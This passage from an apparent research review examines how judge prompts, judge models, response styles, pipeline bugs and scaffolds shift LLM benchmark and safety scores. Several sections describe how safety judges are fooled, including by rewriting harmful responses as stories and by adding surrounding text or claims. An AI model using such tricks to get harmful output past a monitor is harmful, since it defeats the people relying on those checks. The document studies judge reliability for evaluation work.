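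As in the tests of option order, individual answers changed even though the averages were stable. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The answer was right every time or wrong every time for only 52 percent of the questions. The figure was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge and 73 percent across all six benchmarks. People who could see the correct answers made these judgements, so a rigid parser can't explain the changes.

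Other experiments found that format had large effects even when the parser could read nearly every answer. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) split mathematics problems into stages and compared writing the intermediate results as a list with writing them as prose. For Gemma-3 12B, this choice changed accuracy by 25 points. The parser could read every answer in 157 of the 172 conditions and at least 95.5 percent of answers in the rest, so unreadable answers were too rare to explain the gap.

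An instruction meant to help the parser can change the model's answer. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested a model that classifies images of bowel tissue. The prompt included a sentence forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Evaluators add such instructions so that a program can read the output. Removing the sentence raised accuracy by about 19 points on images from both medical centres. Re-scoring the original outputs could not have recovered those points, because the instruction had changed what the model wrote. The result covers only one model and one task.

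The case for a scoring artifact is weakest for harmful requests, because judges of harmful responses usually have no reference answer. Every benchmark in *Flaw or Artifact?* had one, so the judge only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing as the reference.

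## Scoring the same outputs with different judge models and judge prompts

Without a reference answer, a judge has to interpret a reply and decide whether it counts as harmful. The evaluator affects this decision by choosing the judge model and writing its instructions.

Researchers can test the effects of the judge model and the judge prompt by re-scoring stored outputs. Unlike a parser, a judge model can score the same output differently on repeated runs, so researchers also need to measure how much its scores vary when the model and prompt stay the same. When two judges disagree, researchers usually check with human readers, but they don't always agree about harm either.

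### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

Xinran Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tests the effect of judge instructions most directly. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 text requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response with each of twelve prompts at temperature 0. All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour.

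Zhang deliberately varied the prompts in two ways. Each prompt asked the judge either to split the response into claims and assess each one or to give a single overall verdict. Each also either gave the judge an expert persona or used neutral instructions. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. The last column of the table shows the largest range among the three versions of any one combination.

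| Target model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest rate | Range in points | Range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek's twelve rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, about four times the standard error from testing only 400 requests. An ordinary error bar would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty in its score.

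The wording of the prompts had more effect than the planned differences between them. Prompts that asked for an overall verdict gave an average rate of 13.6 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for claim-by-claim prompts. Neutral prompts averaged 12.9 percent and expert personas 11.4 percent. Averaged across these combinations, the first, second and third wordings gave 11.0, 8.4 and 17.0 percent.

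Some of these versions look interchangeable. DeepSeek's rate was 20.3 percent when the judge's system prompt was "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5 percent when it was "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

Zhang points out that the third persona was a "seasoned content safety specialist", which may have made the judge stricter. The persona can't be the whole explanation, because the third neutral versions had no persona and raised the rates just as much. The paper includes the system prompts but not the full messages that followed them, so the cause is unclear.

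### What the twelve prompts do to the ranking

DeepSeek had the highest harmful-response rate under every judge prompt. MiniMax always had the lowest, although GPT-4.1 tied with it once. The order changed in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet under one prompt (7.9 against 5.8 percent) and a lower rate under another (15.0 against 16.8 percent). If the two rates are independent, neither gap is much more than one standard error.

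GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine of the twelve prompts, Sonnet had it under two, and they tied under one. Nearly all of GLM-5's disadvantage came from the six claim-by-claim prompts, where its rate averaged 3.8 points higher than Sonnet's. Under the six overall-verdict prompts, the average gap was almost zero. Rewording the prompts moved both models' rates in the same direction, so it affected this comparison less than the choice between judging individual claims and giving an overall verdict. A setting that has a modest effect on the scores can therefore change a ranking more than one that has a large effect.

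Zhang reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the rankings from different prompts. If there are no ties, two prompts disagree on average about the order of about 5.5 percent of model pairs, or fewer than one of the fifteen pairs here. Only two pairs clearly change order in the published rates: GLM-5 and Sonnet, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet.

Both pairs include Sonnet, which was also the judge. Sonnet may have scored its own style of answer more leniently under some prompts than others. The experiment can't test this because no other judge scored the responses under all twelve prompts.

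Zhang drew new sets of requests at random from the original 400, and in 83.6 percent of these bootstrap samples, at least two of the twelve judge prompts disagreed about the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet. The chance that one randomly chosen prompt would reverse the order is much lower. Across the twelve prompts, the gap between the two models has a mean of 1.9 points and a standard deviation of 2.4, so the earlier formula for rank reversals gives about 21 percent.

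### How much of the effect comes from copyright

The harmful-response rate for requests about copyrighted material varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts. Misinformation varied the next most, by 5.4 points. Chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, cybercrime by 3.5 and illegal activities by 3.1. The judge flagged no responses about harassment under any prompt.

Zhang scored the copyright items with the judge instead of the text-matching program that Mazeika and colleagues use. The definition of harm fits these items poorly, since it isn't obvious whether a paragraph from a novel is "actionable information". Evaluators would avoid this source of variation by following HarmBench's original procedure instead of sending all 400 items to one judge.

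Averaged over the six models, the harmful-response rate ran from 5.7 to 17.6 percent, a range of 11.9 points. Without the copyright requests, the range for the remaining 300 would be roughly 3.5 points at most. This estimate from the published figures averages the ranges of the other categories, weighted by their number of requests. The true range could be smaller, because the categories may not all have reached their highest rates under the same prompt.

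This estimate is uncertain because the paper's category averages imply an overall harmful-response rate of 9.4 percent, while its main table implies 12.2 percent. The range for individual models may also stay wider than the average. If DeepSeek's 24.2-point range came only from copyright, the judge would have had to change its verdict on about 97 of DeepSeek's 100 copyright responses, so other categories probably contributed too.

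Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts disagree but not which one is most accurate. Zhang also used only one response per request, so we can't tell whether the ranking would hold for a new set of outputs. Zhang left out the 4.6 percent of verdicts that the program couldn't read, but these are too few to explain DeepSeek's range.

### Changing the judge model

Zhang also ran a smaller experiment with three judge models, but gave each one different prompts. Compared on the same prompts, using its results from the main experiment, Sonnet was about 3 points stricter than either GLM-5 or MiniMax. GLM-5 received all four of the third versions and had an average harmful-response rate of 14.2 percent, while Sonnet averaged 17.0 percent on those versions. MiniMax averaged 8.6 percent on its prompts, and Sonnet averaged 11.6 percent on the same ones. The difference in prompts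 made GLM-5 appear to be the strictest judge in the smaller experiment, where Sonnet averaged 7.9 percent.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, kept the instructions fixed and changed only the judge. Two target models each answered 900 prompts, made by combining 100 harmful requests with nine known styles of attack. Eight judges sorted the answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table shows the share they labelled as compliance.

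| Judge | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The three judges at the top of the table mostly labelled compliant answers as evasions. Many of the attacks framed the request as fiction or history, and these small judges seem to have reacted to the framing instead of the harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma's answers as compliance, but it still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78 percent of them because most were refusals that both judges recognised. A judge can therefore have high overall agreement and still miss every compliant answer, which is what a safety test is meant to detect.

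Without those three judges, the highest compliance rate for Qwen was still twice the lowest. Human annotators labelled a sample of the same answers, and their labels, weighted to represent the full set, gave a compliance rate of 27.1 percent. Gemini's labels for the sample gave 16.5 percent. The sample was small, but it suggests that the judges that gave higher rates were closer to human opinion.

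All eight judges gave Gemma a lower compliance rate than Qwen, even though Qwen's rate varied by a factor of almost 25 between judges. Some of the gaps between the two models are within sampling error. Comparing scores from different judges can reverse the order. For example, Qwen scored 12.2 percent with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, while Gemma scored 19.9 percent with Claude Opus 5.

The evaluator's rulings on unclear cases also change the scores. Some answers explained how to prevent the crime in the request, and Bin Safi had to decide whether these were refusals or evasions. Calling them evasions added 8.9 points to the share of Qwen's answers that Claude Opus 5 did not count as refusals. Together with two other decisions, this raised the share from 42.3 to 58.7 percent, while the compliance rate rose only from 21.8 to 22.0 percent. Such rulings therefore affect results more in papers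 that report non-refusal as attack success than in papers that report compliance.

Capable judges can also disagree when they receive the same prompt. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 190 turns from attack conversations. GPT-4o labeled 12.1 percent of them as compliance, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7 percent. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o gave the more serious label, so the difference is unlikely to be random error.

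Other pairs of judges give similar overall results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to score about 3,150 responses by Llama 3 8B in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 13.3 percent unsafe and Claude labelled 15.2 percent unsafe. Both labelled the fewest responses unsafe in English and by far the most in Swahili. The judges may have disagreed on more individual responses than the difference between these totals, because opposite disagreements cancel out.

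### When judge errors can reverse a ranking

The earlier formula for a judge's errors explains why some rankings survive a poor judge. Suppose the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for two models. Subtracting one model's expected score from the other's gives

expected measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

As long as the judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, its errors shrink the expected gap between two models' scores but don't reverse it. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling error, so a weak judge makes the models harder to tell apart.

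Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, provide the figures needed to apply this formula. They asked four recent models Chinese questions about harmful topics, both plainly and in versions altered to disguise the topic or pressure the model. Seven specialised safety judges then scored the responses. Stronger language models produced most of the reference labels and experts checked samples, so the labels are not fully independent of model judgement.

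On the altered questions, 24.9 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's responses were unsafe according to the reference labels, compared with 11.7 percent for Qwen3.5. The table shows what three of the judges would measure instead of this 13.2-point gap if each made errors at its average rate on both models.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Expected gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 6.7 |
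| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 2.6 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −3.4 |

PolyGuard flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones, so it would make DeepSeek look safer than Qwen. The other two judges would correctly rank Qwen as safer, although most of the difference would disappear with WildGuard.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still compare them unfairly, because its error rates can vary with the model that wrote the response. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each produce harmful outputs half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, which gives an expected score of 46 percent. For the second system, those rates are 90 and 30 percent, and the expected score is 60 percent.

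Human checks suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, compared human labels with those of two judges on responses from five models. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched the human labels especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Changing the judge can therefore improve one model's score more than another's, even when both judges are about equally accurate overall.

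### When only the style changes

Differences in writing style are one reason a judge might treat models unequally. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 responses from an existing benchmark, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99 percent of the time.

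The table shows the share of harmful responses that each of four safety judges missed.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The story format caused the most trouble. HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses when they were written as stories, compared with 6 in their original form, an increase of 24 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer harmful responses in story form than in the original form, but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. With only 50 responses in each group, an increase of a few points could easily be chance, but an increase of 24 points is less likely to be.

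Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges by adding harmless text around the harmful responses. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, at 93 percent, but some additions made it miss every harmful response. HarmBench's judge was generally more robust, although it missed most harmful responses when the added text was very long. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its performance when someone is trying to fool it.

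In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from four older models, with and without fixed text added before or after each response. They left the responses themselves intact because rewriting a response can subtly change its content. Some additions only changed the tone, while others also made a claim, for instance about the purpose of the response.

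Most judges hardly changed their verdicts, but a few had serious weaknesses. One addition made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9 percent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with a noise floor of 0.5 percent. The same addition changed only 0.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct "unsafe" verdicts. A different addition misled Llama Guard 4 on 12.3 percent of harmful responses. No addition changed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts by more than its noise floor of 1.5 percent.

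The judge prompt also made a large difference. The original prompt told GPT-4o-mini to judge the content and not the tone. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a shorter prompt focused on whether the response contained actionable harmful content, the share of changed verdicts fell from 19.9 to 1.7 percent. The shorter prompt was better suited to this test, so the drop is not simply noise from equivalent wordings.

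The additions that changed the most verdicts were artificial and made claims that could reasonably affect a judge. Additions that altered only the tone changed an average of 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's. These figures are probably better estimates of the effect of ordinary disclaimers, and they are much smaller than most of the effects in Zhang's experiment.

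The judge's error rate depended on which of the four target models wrote the response, even though every response had the same text added to it. The addition that most misled GPT-4o-mini changed its verdicts on 39 percent of Vicuna's harmful responses and 26 percent of Llama 2's, but on only 8 percent of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't show that this changed the safety ranking. They had drawn the original responses from successful attacks and refusals in an existing collection, and the language-model judges already rated 93 to 100 percent of each of the four models' responses unsafe. The model rated safest differed between judges, but for most judges it changed too easily when the researchers resampled the responses.

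Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts. Only one was independent of the paper, and that person saw just part of the sample. Their labels confirmed that 90 were judge errors. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled a response with harmful content as a refusal.

### Near-chance accuracy on outputs from attacks

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), in which four judges averaged 53 or 57 percent accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on a test where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. From these, they built a test set of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack.

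The judges' accuracy varied with the model being tested and the attack. HarmBench's judge was right on 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58 percent of Gemma 3 27B's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't solve the problem, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

The choice of responses makes this result look more general than it is. To save labelling time, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the clear refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified. By the paper's counts, people labelled 5,205 of the flagged responses harmless and 1,437 harmful.

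A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which responses people label. In a hypothetical example, a judge reads 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and flags 45 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. It is right on 950 of the 1,000 responses, or 95 percent. If people label only the 90 flagged responses, a second judge that makes exactly the same decisions will be right on just 45 of them, or 50 percent.

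But a second judge with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would be right on about 93 percent of the 90 flagged responses. The near-chance results therefore suggest that the judges share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues also found that when all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining judge usually did too, with an accuracy of 30 percent or less in the cases they report. A panel of similar judges may therefore agree on the wrong label.

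Shared mistakes are worse for attacks that make many attempts and keep any response the judge flags, because false alarms accumulate. In one of the paper's comparisons, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those.

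### Where judges agree with people

Other studies find that judges agree well with human labels. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two language-model judges with three people on a balanced sample of 80 cases. When they rated whether final responses were unsafe, the average kappa between judges and people was 0.74, and the judges agreed with people at least as closely as the people agreed with one another. The small sample makes this a rough estimate, but the agreement is well above chance.

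An attack doesn't always make a judge unreliable. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between the judge and human annotators in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, on a test built on persuasive attacks. Giving both the same scoring guidelines probably helped. This agreement shows that the judge applies the guidelines much as people do, but not that another evaluator would choose the same guidelines.

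A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. On Yang and colleagues' plain questions, most judges disagreed with the reference labels in fewer than 8 percent of cases in most categories. But only about 1 to 3 percent of the responses to those questions were unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have disagreed even less often. On the altered questions, where unsafe responses were much more common, all the judges except PolyGuard disagreed with the labels in 14 to 24 percent of cases in each category, and PolyGuard's rates were much higher.

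*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge validated on violent content may therefore be a poor choice for testing a financial assistant, even if both tests use the same definition of harm.

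## Audits of whole evaluation pipelines and their model rankings

Most of the experiments described so far changed one setting and held the rest of the pipeline fixed. Auditors instead run a benchmark's released code as published and trace any strange scores back to their cause. This can uncover errors that nobody would have thought to test for, and it shows what happens to a ranking when several settings change at once. However, it is then often hard to tell how much each setting contributed.

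### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Some tasks test factual knowledge, while others require a model to rate the severity of a software flaw or identify the group behind an attack. The ten models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four models specialised in cybersecurity. The benchmarks measure capability, not safety, but their answer keys make it easier to tell when the pipeline has misread a model's answer.

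The auditors first compared each benchmark's documentation with its code on nine settings, such as the stop sequence and the scoring rule. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the documentation left 36 unspecified and contradicted the code on another eight, so the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce the evaluations.

They then found 15 kinds of failure, with at least two in every benchmark. Some changed a single model's score by more than 80 percentage points. The table shows eight of the settings involved. The medians for sampling and partial credit come from the audit's results for individual models. The last column shows whether both values of the setting are defensible.

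| Setting | Benchmark | Largest change in points | Median change in points | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal placeholder in the prompt | CyberMetric | 90.9 | 81.3 (four affected models) | Bug |
| Newline as a stop sequence | RedSage-Bench | 85.9 | One model affected | Bug |
| Five-token output limit | SecEval | 81.1 | One model affected | Bug |
| Exact or prefix matching | RedSage-Bench | 79.7 | 1.3 | Disputable |
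| Log-probabilities or written answers | RedSage-Bench | 40.9 | 2.8 | Defensible |
| Documented or default sampling | CyberMetric | 40.0 | 1.9 | Paper and code disagree |
| Three prompting styles | AthenaBench | 40 | 7 | Defensible |
| Strict or partial credit | CTI-Bench | 30.0 | 14.0 | Defensible |

### A stop sequence that silenced a reasoning model

A stop sequence is text that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. RedSage-Bench's code uses a newline, which makes sense for a model that answers a multiple-choice question with a letter on the first line, because it cuts off any unnecessary explanation.

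Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before its answer. The evaluation stopped generation at the first newline, which comes inside the reasoning, so the model never reached an answer. The parser received an empty output and marked it wrong. This happened throughout the benchmark's 30,000 questions, so the model scored 0.0 percent.

To fix this, Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, stripped out the reasoning before looking for an answer, and raised the output limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens so the model could finish. Qwen3.6 then scored 85.9 percent. The gain reflects all three changes together, since the old limit might have cut off many answers even without the stop sequence.

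An evaluator would probably investigate a score of zero, but other errors the audit found were harder to spot. Under one of the released scoring rules, GPT-OSS 20B scored 25.5 percent on RedSage-Bench, about what guessing would give with four options. A reader who saw only that score might have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity. It averaged 84.7 percent once the auditors had changed the prompt format, the output limit and how they read its answers.

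### Exact and prefix matching

RedSage-Bench's code also scores each output by several rules, none of them labeled as official. Suppose the correct answer is B and a model writes "B" followed by a paragraph of explanation. Exact matching marks this wrong because the whole output isn't "B", while prefix matching marks it right because it checks only whether the output begins with "B".

Primus-Merged, one of the specialised models, often answered in this way. It scored 0.3 percent with exact matching and 80.0 percent with prefix matching on the same stored outputs. A third rule, which searches the output for an option letter, gave 79.0 percent, so the higher figure is probably close to the model's actual level of knowledge.

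The median difference between exact and prefix matching was only 1.3 points. Six of the ten models changed by less than 2 points, but the other four changed by between 24 and 80. One of those four, RedSage-Qwen3, came from the benchmark's own developers and went from 10.8 to 86.0 percent. Changing the matching rule reversed the order of six of the 45 pairs of models.

### Separating bugs from defensible choices

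The largest effects in the audit mostly come from bugs. SecEval's code limited outputs to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The code saved the error messages as answers, and the parser found enough stray letters in them to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4 percent.

CyberMetric's prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions, and another model returned nothing on 490. The 90.9-point effect in the table compares an affected model with the median of the unaffected ones, so it is a rougher estimate than the figures from running or scoring the same model twice.

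Evaluators can legitimately treat unreadable answers in different ways, but the choice can produce absurd scores. On a CTI-Bench task about the causes of software flaws, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the released code dropped the other 998, so the model scored 100 percent. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2 percent. Neither score is a good measure of Gemma-4's knowledge. The model scored 70.9 percent after the auditors fixed the pipeline.

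Among the defensible choices, the size of the change in scores poorly predicted the change in ranking. Giving partial credit on CTI-Bench for naming a related group of attackers raised the median model's score by 14 points but changed the order of only one of the 45 pairs of models. Switching RedSage-Bench from written answers to log-probability scoring changed the median model's score by 2.8 points but reversed 14 of the 28 pairs among the eight models that allow both methods.

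Ten of those 14 reversals involved Gemma-4 or Qwen3.6. Gemma scored 45.7 percent and Qwen 85.9 percent with written answers, but with log-probabilities Gemma scored 86.6 percent and Qwen 59.2 percent. However, Gemma's written answers averaged 86.9 percent in the auditors' corrected set-up, almost the same as its log-probability score. Much of the gap between its two original scores therefore seems to come from the original prompt and parser, not from having to write an answer. Qwen's written answers averaged 87.3 percent in the corrected set-up, still far above its log-probability score.

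### Rankings under a common set-up

The audit's final experiment ran every model through the same pipeline. The pipeline used greedy decoding, each model's own chat template, no stop sequence and a judge that compared responses with the answer key. The judge was GPT-5.4, also one of the tested models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 99.6 percent of its verdicts on the other nine models.

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark, and 35 of the 80 model-benchmark pairs shifted by that much. The rank correlation between the original and common set-ups was −0.47 on the smallest benchmark, which has 100 questions, and 0.03 on SecEval. On the other six, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.73.

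GPT-5.4 was the exception only because the comparison started from its repaired SecEval score. With the 0.3 percent that the released code produced, it would have started last on that benchmark and moved up nine places. The original ranking for RedSage-Bench was also computed without the stop-sequence bug. The reported changes in rank therefore don't depend on the two biggest failures.

They still include other repairs. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, largely because the original pipelines had failed to get or read its answers. The results show how misleading a ranking from released benchmark code can be, but they probably overstate how much a ranking would vary among set-ups that all worked properly.

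Sampling error doesn't explain the large shifts. Berriche and colleagues redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of the draws. They did not repeat the model runs, so it is unknown how much the results vary from run to run. The order of some neighbouring models in the new rankings is also uncertain. On SecBench, for example, the top three models scored between 87.7 and 89.7 percent, with overlapping intervals.

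The auditors also separated the effects of generating new outputs and scoring them differently. On AthenaBench, the correlation between rankings was 0.34 when they changed the prompts and generation settings but kept one parser, and 0.99 when they kept the new outputs and replaced the parser with the judge. On five of the eight benchmarks, new outputs caused more of the reordering than the change in scoring did, so a study that only re-scored stored outputs would have missed much of it.

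The strongest models had more stable rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both kept the same rank on five benchmarks. Most rank changes were among models with lower original scores, where a formatting failure could easily affect the score more than a difference in knowledge.

### Safety scores in four deployment set-ups

Gringras ran a comparable study on safety tests. The main experiment covered six models and four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, Anthropic's sycophancy items, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench. Each model answered every item directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise one or more calls to a model. The scaffolds were ReAct, map-reduce (which splits a question into parts), and a critic (a copy of the model that reviewed the first answer before the model could revise it). The October 2026 version of the paper analyses 60,112 scored outputs.

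The table shows the percentage of safe answers across all the benchmarks. The scaffold scores are the direct scores plus the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.1. Gemini 3 Pro's figures leave out sycophancy, the test with the lowest scores, so they can't be compared with the other models' figures.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | With a critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
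| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.4 |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9 to 68.6 percent.

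Opus had the highest score of the five comparable models in every set-up, although its lead fell from 11.8 points to 1.8 under map-reduce. The order of the other four changed. Four of the ten pairs of models reversed order between direct use and map-reduce, but only one of those four pairs differed clearly in both set-ups. DeepSeek was 3.2 points safer than Llama (2.5 standard errors) when answering directly, but 12.8 points less safe (almost ten standard errors) under map-reduce.

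Scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages did. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and raised those on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4. On the sycophancy items, Opus fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent while GPT-5.2 rose from 42.5 to 45.8. Opus went from leading GPT-5.2 by about two standard errors to trailing it by more than four.

A company's scaffold is part of its product, so a difference in scores between scaffolds can be a real finding about that product. The difference is less informative if the scaffold changed the test itself, as map-reduce did.

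### How map-reduce lost the answer options

One TruthfulQA question asks about cracking your knuckles a lot and lists possible answers. Hypothetically, the model might split it into two questions, one about what makes the sound and another about links to arthritis. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, then answer these questions. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and must choose one of the options.

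The workers rarely see the answer options, so they may give reasonable answers that don't settle which option is right, or that point towards the wrong one. Gringras recorded the prompts from 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the prompts to be divided, but in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. In effect, most workers received an open-ended question, and the separate comparison of matched formats showed that this can change a safety score considerably.

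To test the explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The test used 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
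| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60 percent of the total loss. Opus regained 91 percent of its loss, and Llama regained none. The note to the workers may also have helped, so the restored options may not account for the whole recovery. Still, much of the apparent decline in safety came from workers answering a different question.

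### What the variance shares mean

Gringras also estimated how much of the variation among the 60,112 outcomes each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Variation within each combination | 77.6% |

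The scaffold explains only 0.5 percent of the variance, but a small share is compatible with a 7-point drop in safety, because each outcome is either safe or unsafe and most variation in such data lies between individual answers. If half the answers came from a set-up that was safe 75.9 percent of the time and half from one that was safe 68.6 percent of the time, the set-up would explain only 0.7 percent of the variance. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

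The benchmark's large share reflects differences in difficulty. In direct use, models gave safe answers to 90.8 percent of BBQ questions but only 33.8 percent of the sycophancy items. Such a difference affects every model and doesn't change their order. The interaction between model and benchmark matters more for rankings. Its share is 1.9 percent, slightly larger than the 1.5 percent for the models themselves, so knowing which model is safer on average is little help in predicting which is safer on a particular test.

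In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues similarly found that one component explained 95 percent of the variance in their table of 23 tasks and ten models, and concluded that most of the tasks measure the same thing. But they standardised the table's columns, which appear to be the models, so the component may mostly reflect that some tasks are hard for every model. This would explain how similar tasks could rank the models very differently. Kendall's tau was only 0.29 between the two tasks on rating software flaws and 0.24 between the two on identifying attackers.

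### The reliability of an overall safety score

If models' positions depend on the benchmark, an average over four benchmarks may not rank them reliably. Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, meaning that about 25% of the variation in this average reflects lasting differences between models. The estimate treats both the benchmarks and the scaffolds as samples from larger sets.

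The estimated standard deviation between models was about 2.6 percentage points. A coefficient of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points from the study's particular benchmarks and scaffolds. On these figures, the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds typically changes an overall score more than the choice of model does.

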